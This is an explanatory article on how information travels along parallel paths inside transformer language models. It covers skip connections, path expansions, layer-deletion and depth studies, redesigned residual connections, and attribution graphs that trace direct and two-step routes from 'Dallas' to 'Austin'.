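# Parallel paths and shortcuts inside transformer language models

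## Transformers, internal paths and three meanings of "shortcut"

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Information about a word can reach the prediction through dozens of processing layers, through only a few, or by bypassing them all, and researchers call each such route a path. Several paths often make the same next word more likely, and some leave out a step that a person would think necessary. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path ran from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", while others went directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". Such work is part of mechanistic interpretability,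 the field that tries to establish which computations inside a network produce its outputs.

### One token from embedding to logits

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. If the input is "In 2008 voters elected Barack", the model looks up the last token, "Barack", in the embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. That vector is the first state of the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads and adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the vector's length at hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each token position has its own stream, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the whole model as a set of parallel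 streams.

The vector then passes through the layers, of which GPT-3 has 96. Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads that work side by side. At the "Barack" position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position up to and including its own. The softmax function turns the resulting match scores into weights that add up to one, which form the head's attention pattern. The head multiplies the value vector from each position by that position's weight, sums the results and writes the sum into the stream at "Barack". One head might put most of its weight on "elected" and bring over information about politics. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it copies, because one pair of weight matrices sets the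 attention pattern and another pair determines what the head copies.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feedforward network) processes each position separately. Its first matrix compares the stream with thousands of learned patterns, and a nonlinear function turns each match into the activation of one neuron. Its second matrix then writes a vector for each neuron back into the stream, scaled by that neuron's activation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common comparison with memory lookup, in which the pattern is the key and the vector is the stored value.

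Both blocks follow the same rule:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \text{block}(x)$$

In current models, each block receives a rescaled copy of the stream, while the stream itself continues without rescaling. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore writes the attention step as $x + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(x))$, and the MLP step has the same form. The "$x\,+$" is the skip connection, which carries a layer's input past the layer unchanged and adds it to the layer's output. Because of it, whatever the embedding of "Barack" put into the stream is still there many layers later, unless a block writes the negative of it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few neurons and heads do this.

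After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final state at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The final state is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so every logit is a sum too. Ferrando and colleagues write it out as the contribution of the original embedding, plus that of every attention head, plus that of every MLP. Suppose the embedding of "Barack" adds 2 to the logit of "Obama", the heads together add 3 and the MLPs subtract 1. The logit is then 4. (One complication is that models also rescale the stream just before the unembedding, by a factor that depends on the whole sum. The bookkeeping works if one treats that factor as a constant.)

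Residual connections are still ubiquitous in large language models, according to *mHC-SSM* (2026), though some researchers have begun to alter them. Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream at each position with several streams, and learned matrices mix these at every layer. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with four such streams. They point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream.

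### Features, circuits and interventions

Single neurons are poor units of explanation because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the model's activations that respond to a recognisable property or concept. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that activates on text about law and government in Texas.

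A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analysed, a single head can attend from "in" back to an earlier "keep" and raise the probability of "mind". That head, with the weights that connect it to those three words, is about the smallest circuit possible. Definitions vary slightly. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a circuit as the path through the components that lets a model solve a task, while Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a sparse subgraph of the model.

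Li and Subramani give reasons to doubt that a circuit is machinery dedicated to one task, as the word can suggest. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks were consistent across a task's examples. By one extraction method, components that recurred in at least half of the examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. But disabling a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did (5.4 points by their other method). Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks but less consistent, with the median overlap falling to about 4%.

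Disabling a component in this way is called ablation, which means removing or neutralising its output, often by setting it to zero, and then measuring what changes. In their four-stream model, Peng and colleagues set two streams to zero, then restored one and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this undid. Averaged over the layers, restoring stream 0 undid 81% of the damage from zeroing streams 0 and 2, and restoring stream 2 undid 75%. For streams 1 and 3, the figures were 67% and 82%. These results come from one small model with little factual knowledge (it passed the knowledge check on 65 of 21,919 factual prompts), so the percentages may not hold for others. But in any model where two routes carry much the same information, ablating only one can make it look unimportant.

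Activation patching replaces an activation rather than erasing it, as ablation would. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and observes the output. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) applied this to prompts that combine a context with a question. For example, the first prompt might ask for a character's name, while the second tells a different story and asks for a city. The effect of copying a residual-stream state from the first run into the second depends on the layer. In early layers, the output doesn't change. In late layers, the model gives the first prompt's answer. In a span of layers within 40% to 80% of the model's depth, it answers the first prompt's question using the second prompt's story, giving the name of the character in that story. So at that depth the copied state contains the question but not yet the answer. The pattern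 held in every model that could do the task.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Patching tests one location at a time, and the researcher has to guess where to look. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for mapping many steps at once. The researchers use a replacement model, a more interpretable model that imitates the original model's MLPs. It has features instead of neurons, and they train it to match the MLPs' outputs while keeping nearly all features inactive on any given token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

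The replacement only roughly imitates the original model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original in half of the test cases, excluding easy ones where the original gave one token a probability above 80%. So for each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms that make up the difference between the replacement's activations and the original's. They also fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values the original model computed. The direct effect of one active feature on the input of another is then linear and can be calculated directly.

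The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the features active on that one prompt, together with the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. Its edges are estimated direct effects. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The edges that arrive at a feature add up to the feature's total input. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the graph. At the default settings it removes about nine nodes in ten and gives up a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.

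Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their test model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital" excite features for putting a D in the right place in an acronym, and "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G. These in turn excite features that promote "DAG" as the output. Each group of features also has a direct edge to the output. "National" hardly appears in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly influences where the heads attend, which the graph cannot show because it holds attention patterns fixed.

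A "direct" connection in such a graph is one with no other feature in between. The information may still have passed through attention heads, because heads are part of the graph's edges, not nodes. The graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original, so researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or exciting the features in the original model.

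### Three things called a shortcut

The oldest meaning of "shortcut" in this subject is a skip connection, which the designer builds into the network before training and which operates on every input. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) addressed the problem that, beyond a certain depth, adding layers to a network made it worse even on its own training data. The extra layers could in principle pass their input along unchanged and leave the network as good as before, but training did not find that solution. The paper added "shortcut connections" that carry the input $x$ around a few layers, so that the layers only have to learn a correction $F(x)$ and the output is $F(x) + x$. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error of plain networks from 27.9% to 28.5%, but lowered it from 27.9% to 25.0% in networks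 with these connections. The idea had precursors, among them highway networks, whose bypasses have adjustable gates. A follow-up, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), aimed for a "direct" path through the entire network, and the residual stream of a transformer is such a path.

A direct path runs from a source to a target and bypasses an intermediate step that another path goes through. The path view of transformers goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who showed that one can rewrite a small attention-only model as a sum of end-to-end paths. They used "direct path" only for the route from the embedding to the unembedding that passes through no layers. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used the wider sense when they listed "convergent paths and shortcuts" among the structures they repeatedly found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Convergent paths are two or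 more paths that influence the same target. In Haiku they often differed in length, as with the paths from "Dallas" to "Austin". Biologists call this arrangement a coherent feedforward loop. Skip connections make such paths available throughout the model, but whether a given path has any effect depends on the trained weights.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines learned shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. For example, an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them fails when a cow is on a beach. In a language model, the equivalent is an association or rule of thumb that gives an answer without the steps the task calls for. A network can learn shortcuts without having skip connections. Geirhos and colleagues trained an ordinary three-layer, fully connected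 network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by position, so it did no better than chance once position no longer matched shape.

The token "Barack" shows how the three meanings relate. Skip connections carry its embedding past every layer to the unembedding, which makes a direct path possible. Elhage and colleagues found that models use this path for word pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Using the pairing to complete "In 2008 voters elected Barack" is not a learned shortcut, because the task is to predict the next word and the pairing is good evidence about it. If "Barack" appears near the end of a story about a dentist named Barack Levy, the right continuation requires looking back to the start of the story, but the direct path still pushes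 the prediction towards "Obama". Which surname the model predicts depends on how strongly the heads that attend to "Levy" push towards that name instead.

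## How skip connections create many paths, and which ones models use

The skip connection around each block of a transformer gives information two ways forward, through the block or around it unchanged. A path from input to output is one series of these choices, and its length is the number of blocks it passes through. Each added block doubles the number of paths, so a large model has far more than anyone could inspect, though most contribute very little.

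### Eight paths through three blocks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, worked out this view for the image-recognition networks that He and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. Write each block as $1 + f$, where 1 stands for the skip connection and $f$ for whatever the block computes. Three blocks in a row turn an input $x$ into

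$$y = (1+f_3)(1+f_2)(1+f_1)\,x$$

If the blocks are linear, the brackets multiply out as in school algebra, except that the order of the blocks matters:

$$y = x + f_1x + f_2x + f_3x + f_2f_1x + f_3f_1x + f_3f_2x + f_3f_2f_1x$$

Each term is a path. The lone $x$ skips all three blocks, while $f_3f_1x$ passes through the first and third blocks and skips the second. There is one path of length 0, three of length 1, three of length 2 and one of length 3. Without skip connections, only the last term would exist.

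A network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, and the number of length $k$ is the binomial coefficient

$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

Most paths pass through about half of the blocks. In the 54-block network that Veit and colleagues studied, more than 95% of paths pass through between 19 and 35 blocks. GPT-3 has 96 layers with two blocks each, which makes 192 blocks and about $6 \times 10^{57}$ paths. Only one of these paths bypasses every block, and only 192 pass through exactly one. But these counts don't measure how much each path affects the output.

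### Why the split is exact only for linear blocks

Real blocks are nonlinear because MLPs apply a nonlinear function to each neuron and attention uses softmax. The second block receives the sum $x + f_1(x)$, and its output usually differs from the sum of the outputs it would give for $x$ and $f_1(x)$ separately. Suppose $f_2$ squares its input, $x$ is 3 and $f_1(x)$ is 1. The block outputs $(3+1)^2 = 16$, but the two paths computed separately give $9 + 1 = 10$. The remaining 6 comes from the interaction between the two inputs, so it belongs to neither path alone.

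A neuron with a threshold is a more realistic case. Suppose it outputs zero unless its input exceeds 1, and it receives 0.6 along each of two paths. Together the paths activate it, but cutting either one removes the whole effect, so there is no single right answer to how much each contributed.

Veit and colleagues left the term $f_2(x + f_1(x))$ unsplit. Their $2^n$ paths are therefore routes along which information can flow, and not $2^n$ separate quantities that add up to the output. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derived an expansion that also covers nonlinear blocks. For the second block it begins

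$$f_2(x + f_1(x)) = f_2(x) + f_2'(x)\,f_1(x) + \dots$$

where $f_2'(x)$ describes how the block's output responds to small changes around $x$. In the squaring example the first term is 9, the second is $6 \times 1 = 6$, and the rest of the series supplies the remaining 1. The two-block term is not $f_2(f_1(x))$, as the simple picture suggests. It is the first block's output passed through a linear approximation of the second block, and that approximation depends on $x$, which arrived by the skip connection. So even the path through both blocks is not independent of the path around the first. Later terms involve higher derivatives, and Dherin and Munn describe them as much harder to interpret.

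Dherin and Munn argue that the large number of terms makes signals grow uncontrollably in very deep residual networks that lack normalization (the rescaling step before each block). When they multiplied each block's output by $1/n$, networks with thousands of layers trained without normalization, though they were less accurate than normalized ones. Multiplying by $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead recovered much or all of the lost accuracy.

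### A two-layer model with 169 paths

Attention-only models come closest to the linear case. The softmax that sets a head's attention pattern is nonlinear, but the rest of the head only takes weighted sums and multiplies by matrices. If one fixes the patterns at the values the model computed for a given prompt, every head becomes linear. Elhage and colleagues built their path expansion on this. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) follows the same route and sets aside MLPs and normalization. For two layers with $h$ heads each, the logits are

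$$W_U\Big(1+\sum_{j=1}^{h} B_j\Big)\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{h} A_i\Big)W_E\,t$$

Here $t$ stands for the input tokens, $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and $A_i$ and $B_j$ are the heads of the first and second layers. With $h$ heads per layer, multiplying out gives one direct path, $2h$ paths through a single head, and $h^2$ paths through one head in each layer. For $h = 12$, that is $1 + 24 + 144 = 169$ paths. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) gives the general rule that a model with $L$ attention layers and $H$ heads per layer has $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths of length $l$.

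The direct path, $W_U W_E$, is in effect a table with a score for every pair of current token and next token. It uses no information from other positions, so the best it can learn is how often each token follows the current one. This is enough to raise the score of "Obama" after "Barack". According to *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the direct path in larger models covers whatever statistics of this sort the other components don't. A path through one head can add information from an earlier token, and a path through two heads can move information twice.

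Fixing the attention patterns hides an important way heads work together. Take a text that contains "Barack Levy" early on and ends with "Barack". A first-layer head can record at each position which token came before it, so the position of "Levy" holds a trace of "Barack". At the end of the text, a second-layer head, called an induction head, uses that trace to attend to "Levy" and copies the name towards the output. With the patterns fixed, this copying appears as a path through the induction head alone, even though the first-layer head determined where the induction head attended.

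*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) tested how much induction heads matter in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. By the count above, this model has 81 paths, and 18 of them run through one of its two induction heads. Path patching replaces the values carried along chosen paths with values from other text. Patching the paths through the induction heads changed the model's loss by an average of 0.702 per token, equivalent to roughly doubling or halving the probability of the actual next token. So a minority of paths can account for a large part of a model's predictions.

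Which paths those are depends on training. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers, with one attention block and one MLP per layer, on sequences from a set of random processes. Each process had ten states, and the next state depended only on the current one. The researchers drew the model as a graph of blocks, replaced the vector on one edge at a time with its average, and measured how far the prediction moved. They found four circuits:

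- Early in training, the first attention block averages over the sequence, and the first MLP turns the resulting frequencies directly into a prediction. The current state has almost no influence.
- With few processes in the training data, the model goes on to combine those frequencies with the current state, and both MLPs use them to retrieve a memorised process.
- Later it memorises the processes more fully, with a circuit that needs both attention blocks and both MLPs.
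- With many processes, it instead forms an induction head and predicts from what followed the current state earlier in the sequence.

All of these models had the same architecture, so they had the same possible paths. The number of processes and the length of training determined which paths they used to make predictions.

### Early evidence for short paths

Veit and colleagues ran their main experiments on a network that classifies small photographs and has 54 blocks, or 110 layers by their count. They deleted one block at a time from the trained network and left its skip connection in place. Deleting a block did not noticeably change the error, except for a few blocks that reduce the resolution of the image. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. The path view explains the difference, because a deletion breaks the only path in a plain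 network but leaves half the paths in a residual network intact.

Deleting ten blocks leaves only about one path in a thousand, but the error stayed around 20%, compared with about 6% for the full network. Deletion removes a larger share of long paths than short ones, because a path survives only if it avoids every deleted block. Veit and colleagues' formula implies that about 34% of five-block paths survive the loss of ten blocks, but only 0.04% of 27-block paths do. These results are what one would expect if the network relies mainly on short paths.

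To test that idea, the researchers measured gradients, the signals that travel backwards through a network during training and determine how each weight changes. They found that the gradient along a single path shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passed through. They then multiplied the average gradient at each path length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up 0.45% of all paths. As a check, they retrained the network with a random 23 of the 54 blocks active at each step, so that training used mostly paths of that length. The resulting error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for ordinary training, a difference that was not statistically significant.

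This is good evidence that training didn't need the long paths. It is weaker evidence about which paths a finished network uses, because a path with a weak training signal may still affect the answer. The comparison with an ensemble, a group of separate models whose outputs are averaged, is also loose because, as Dherin and Munn point out, the paths share blocks and so are not independent.

A follow-up, *Multi-Residual Networks* (Abdi and Nahavandi, 2016), found that more parallel routes could replace much of a network's depth, but not all of it. Abdi and Nahavandi put several functions side by side in each block. With ten functions per block, a 14-layer network had an error of 6.42%, while two versions of the 110-layer network with the same number of parameters had errors of 6.37% and 6.61%. With 8 layers and 23 functions per block, the error rose to 7.37%.

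In transformers, skip connections also prevent a problem specific to attention. If a model only averages the vectors at different positions, layer after layer, the vectors become more alike. This makes the attention patterns more alike too, which makes the vectors converge faster. Dong and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the weights, each layer roughly cubes the differences between positions. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.001 after one layer and 0.000000001 after two. Every position ends up with the same vector, so the model can no longer distinguish between tokens. With skip connections, the path around all the heads preserves the original differences.

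When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the vectors did collapse in this way. The MLPs did little to stop the collapse, although in theory they can slow it down. Dong and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the MLPs' small effect, since removing the skip connections gave them inputs unlike those they were trained on.

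They also tested paths of different lengths. They trained three six-layer models with two or three heads per layer to memorise random labels, sort letters, and find the points on the outer edge of a cluster. Then they computed the output of sampled paths of a single length. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while longer paths did little better than guessing. The path through no heads was useless because it has no access to other tokens. Dong and colleagues concluded that transformers rely almost exclusively on short paths. That seems too strong, because a long path that is useless by itself may still supply a correction that matters once the model adds it to the others. The tasks were also far simpler than predicting text.

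### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion experiment in transformers, which its authors believed had not been done before. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other single layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in several language models. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers withstood the changes better. The researchers proposed that models work in four stages: the first layers combine neighbouring tokens, the next ones build up features, later ones turn these into candidate predictions, and the last layer removes noise.

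Swapping is informative because of what it leaves alone. For two linear blocks, the normal and the swapped order give

$$(1+f_2)(1+f_1) = 1 + f_1 + f_2 + f_2f_1$$

$$(1+f_1)(1+f_2) = 1 + f_1 + f_2 + f_1f_2$$

Swapping two blocks changes only the path through both of them, and the direct path and both one-block paths stay the same. If a swap does little harm, either that path contributes little or the order of its two steps hardly matters. Deleting a block is a harsher change because it also removes that block's one-block path.

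*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares two tests of whether layers are interchangeable: overwriting one layer's weights with a copy of another's, and swapping the two layers. In every model Garcia tested, swapping disturbed the predictions no more than overwriting did. Garcia ran the overwriting test on all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium, an older model with 24 layers, and measured the change in predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The most interchangeable pairs, nearly all of them between the fifth and ninth layers, scored about 0.04. Every pair that included the first or last layer scored above 2.

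Garcia then used such tests to decide which layers to delete. In Qwen3-8B, a more recent open model, deleting the layer picked by the trading-places test raised perplexity by 2.5%, while deleting one picked because its internal representations resembled its neighbour's raised it by 9.6%. When three layers were deleted, the increases were 10.2% and 24.3%. Layers with similar representations can therefore still have different functions. Choosing layers by trading places was several times safer than choosing them by overwriting in Qwen3-8B, but the two tests worked equally well in Llama-3.1-8B. Whether a layer appears redundant thus depends on both the test and the model.

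### How much depth language models use

If models can lose a layer so easily, perhaps they don't build long chains of computation. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examined this possibility, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. It focused on mathematics because earlier studies had found mathematical performance the most fragile. For example, Gromov and colleagues had removed half of a model's layers with little damage to its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but its performance on mathematical problems got worse.

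The researchers gave the model ten school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset, skipped one layer at a time, and recorded how much the output of each later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had large effects on later layers. Skipping one in the second half hardly affected the other layers, but it affected the final prediction about as much as skipping an early one. The late layers therefore work largely in parallel. Each reads the stream and adds an adjustment that reaches the output without much further processing, so a path through many late layers would contribute little.

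In a second version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the model now had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. So the model makes little use of what late layers compute at one token when it processes later tokens. To see what the late layers do, they used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model to get a provisional prediction. This prediction began to move towards the final one around the middle of the model. They concluded that the second half mainly refines the next-token probabilities.

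For each problem, the researchers calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how much each layer influenced later computation. The score did not rise with difficulty on MATH, a set of competition-style questions, or with the number of steps on MQuAKE, a set of multi-step factual questions. One would expect it to rise, because harder problems should need more steps in sequence and therefore deeper layers. The test used 20 problems for each difficulty level of MATH and 20 for each number of steps in MQuAKE.

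Csordás and colleagues infer that the models use a fixed amount of computation for everything they process and do not break harder problems into more successive steps. The depth score supports the first claim better than the second, because a model could work through two steps within the first half of its layers and leave the average unchanged. The researchers' example of a two-step question was less clear than their arithmetic example, but it also showed no useful computation in the second half.

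They also trained a linear map for every pair of layers in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 14B to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so a layer a third of the way up the small model corresponded to one a third of the way up the large one. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers, though it may also do new work, because the maps leave part of its activity unpredicted.

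Fixed depth may be avoidable. When the researchers trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, the models used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that applies the same layers repeatedly, and stronger still when models were trained to predict only the answer and not the question. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model mostly failed to produce this effect.

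None of these experiments isolates a single path. Skipping a layer removes every path that goes through it, short or long, and later components may partly make up for the loss. The results are averages over whole layers, so even if most computation is shallow, a particular answer could still depend on a chain of several steps.

### Redesigned skip connections

An ordinary skip connection adds every block's output to the stream with the same weight. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that the stream grows as it passes through the layers, so each layer's share of it shrinks. The Kimi team, which developed an alternative to ordinary skip connections, calls this dilution. It may partly explain why late layers have so little influence on each other. Csordás and colleagues note that a growing stream is harder for a later layer to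 redirect, and that most training methods discourage the large weights that would compensate.

For hyper-connections, with their several parallel streams, *mHC-SSM* gives the update rule as

$$x_{l+1} = H^{\text{res}}_l x_l + \left(H^{\text{post}}_l\right)^{\mathsf T} F\!\left(H^{\text{pre}}_l x_l\right)$$

The learned weights $H^{\text{pre}}$ combine the streams into one input for the block $F$, and $H^{\text{post}}$ distributes the block's output back over the streams. The matrix $H^{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams as they skip the block, and it replaces the 1 in $1 + f$ in the path expansion. Information that skips a block can therefore move between streams and change in strength. Across many layers, the $H^{\text{res}}$ matrices are multiplied together. If they are unconstrained, their product can amplify or weaken the signal without limit, which removes the original advantage of a skip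 connection.

DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) addresses this with manifold-constrained hyper-connections. It requires $H^{\text{res}}$ to be doubly stochastic, meaning no entry is negative and every row and column adds up to one. Suppose two streams hold the values 4 and 2, and each keeps 90% of its own value and takes 10% of the other's. The new values are 3.8 and 2.2, and the total is still 6. The product of two such matrices has the same property, so the average strength of the signal stays the same through any number of layers. The direct path therefore delivers a mixture of the original streams to the output, whereas an ordinary skip connection would deliver an exact copy. Hyper-connections add little arithmetic, but the wider stream requires moving more data in and out of memory. DeepSeek's V4 models use mHC, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

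The Kimi team's attention residuals drop the running sum altogether. In the notation of *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026), the input to block $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = \sum_{r=0}^{\ell-1} \pi_{r\to\ell}\, v_r$$

where $v_0$ is the token's embedding, every other $v_r$ is the output of an earlier block, and the weights $\pi$ are positive and add up to one. In an ordinary model all the weights would be 1. Here each block has a learned query, which it compares with the earlier outputs to set the weights, much as an attention head compares tokens. A late block can thus draw heavily on the embedding and almost ignore the blocks in between.

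Storing every earlier output takes memory, so *Depth Memory* (2026) also describes a version that uses less. It divides the layers into groups and keeps one sum for each completed group. A later block can then no longer choose between individual layers in a completed group.

The weights in attention residuals set how much each block draws from each earlier one, but they don't measure influence. A large weight on a small vector may contribute less than a small weight on a large one, and the block may not use what it receives. The weights also depend on the earlier outputs, so splitting the computation exactly into paths again requires holding the weights constant.

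Better accuracy from any of these designs would not show which routes a model uses either, because a redesigned connection may simply make training easier. Researchers would have to intervene on the trained model to find out, for example by ablating individual streams. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) says that research into how trained models use their multiple streams has only recently begun. It proposes giving different streams different training objectives, so that they are partly specialised from the start. The deletion and depth experiments on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen all used models with a single stream and ordinary skip connections, so their results may not hold for multi-stream models such as DeepSeek-V4.

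## Direct and two-step routes to the same answer

Researchers have to trace individual paths to find out whether a particular answer depends on a chain of steps. One well-studied case is Claude 3.5 Haiku completing the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model performs the two steps and uses shortcuts in parallel.

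### The paths from "Dallas" to "Austin"

The researchers built an attribution graph for the prompt and sorted its features by hand into groups with related meanings. Two chains of influence meet at a group they call "say Austin", whose features raise the score of that word:

- Features for "Dallas" excite features for Texas, which excite "say Austin". This is the mediated path.
- Features for the word "capital" excite a group called "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general and excites "say Austin" too.

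Only "Austin" fits both chains. Texas by itself fits "Houston" just as well, and "say a capital" by itself fits "Sacramento" just as well.

The graph also has direct positive connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, with no Texas feature in between. A general association between the two names could produce these connections without the model having memorised a particular sentence, since Dallas and Austin are large cities in the same state and texts often mention them together.

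Lindsey and colleagues compare this arrangement to a coherent feedforward loop, a term from the biologist Uri Alon's classification of wiring patterns in living cells. In such a loop, gene X switches on gene Y, and both switch on gene Z. The loop is coherent because the direct and indirect routes have the same effect on Z. If X switched Z on while Y switched it off, the loop would be incoherent. Here "Dallas" is X, "Texas" is Y and "Austin" is Z. The pattern appears twice more near the output, where "Texas" and "say a capital" each raise the score of "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin".

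The loops in cells and transformers are wired alike but may not serve the same purpose. In a cell, the indirect route is slower because the cell must first make the protein that Y encodes. If Z needs both signals, a brief burst of X will not switch it on, so the loop filters out noise. A transformer runs through its layers once for each token, and there is no evidence that the loop has a similar function there.

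### Adding up influence over several steps

An edge in the graph, $A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$, multiplies the source feature's activation by a connection strength, which is itself a sum:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_p w_p$$

Each $p$ is a route from source to target through only skip connections and attention heads. Suppose a source with activation 2 reaches its target through one head with strength 0.5 and through another with strength −0.1. The edge is then $2 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = 0.8$. A single "direct" edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" can therefore combine many of the paths that the skip connections create. If the two features are at different positions, every path includes at least one head, because only heads move information between positions.

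Edges measure only direct effects. To measure effects that run through other features, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those arriving at each node add up to one. Each edge then gives the share of a target's input that comes from one source. Multiplying the shares along a route gives the influence through that route, and adding up routes of every length gives the total:

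$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Here $A$ is the table of rescaled edges, with a row for each target and a column for each source, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $A^2$ contains the influence through all two-step routes, $A^3$ through all three-step routes, and so on. The series ends because edges only run forwards, so no route can loop.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose "Austin" takes 0.6 of its input from "Texas", 0.3 from "say a capital" and 0.1 from "Dallas", while "Texas" takes 0.8 of its input from "Dallas". With the nodes in the order Dallas, Texas, "say a capital", Austin, the table is

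$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.6 & 0.3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The only two-step route is Dallas → Texas → Austin, so $A^2$ has a single nonzero entry, $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is

$$B_{\text{Austin},\,\text{Dallas}} = 0.1 + 0.48 = 0.58$$

About 17% of this influence is direct and 83% goes through "Texas".

These totals can overlap. "Texas" has an influence of 0.6 and "Dallas" has 0.58, but they don't add up to 1.18 worth of separate causes, because the 0.48 that travels from "Dallas" through "Texas" is counted in both. Because $B$ uses absolute values, it also doesn't show whether a feature makes the answer more or less likely. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature late in the model that makes "Austin" less likely just when "Austin" is about to be the next word, and in $B$ this feature would look like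 one that supports "Austin". Determining whether a feedforward loop is coherent therefore requires the signs of the original edges.

A share of the input also does not show what would happen without it. A feature in the replacement model stays at zero until its total input passes a threshold. If the "Austin" feature in the example needed an input of 0.5, removing only the direct edge would leave 0.9, and the feature would stay active. The direct edge alone would supply 0.1, or 0.4 together with "say a capital", and the feature would be inactive in either case.

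### Changing the middle step

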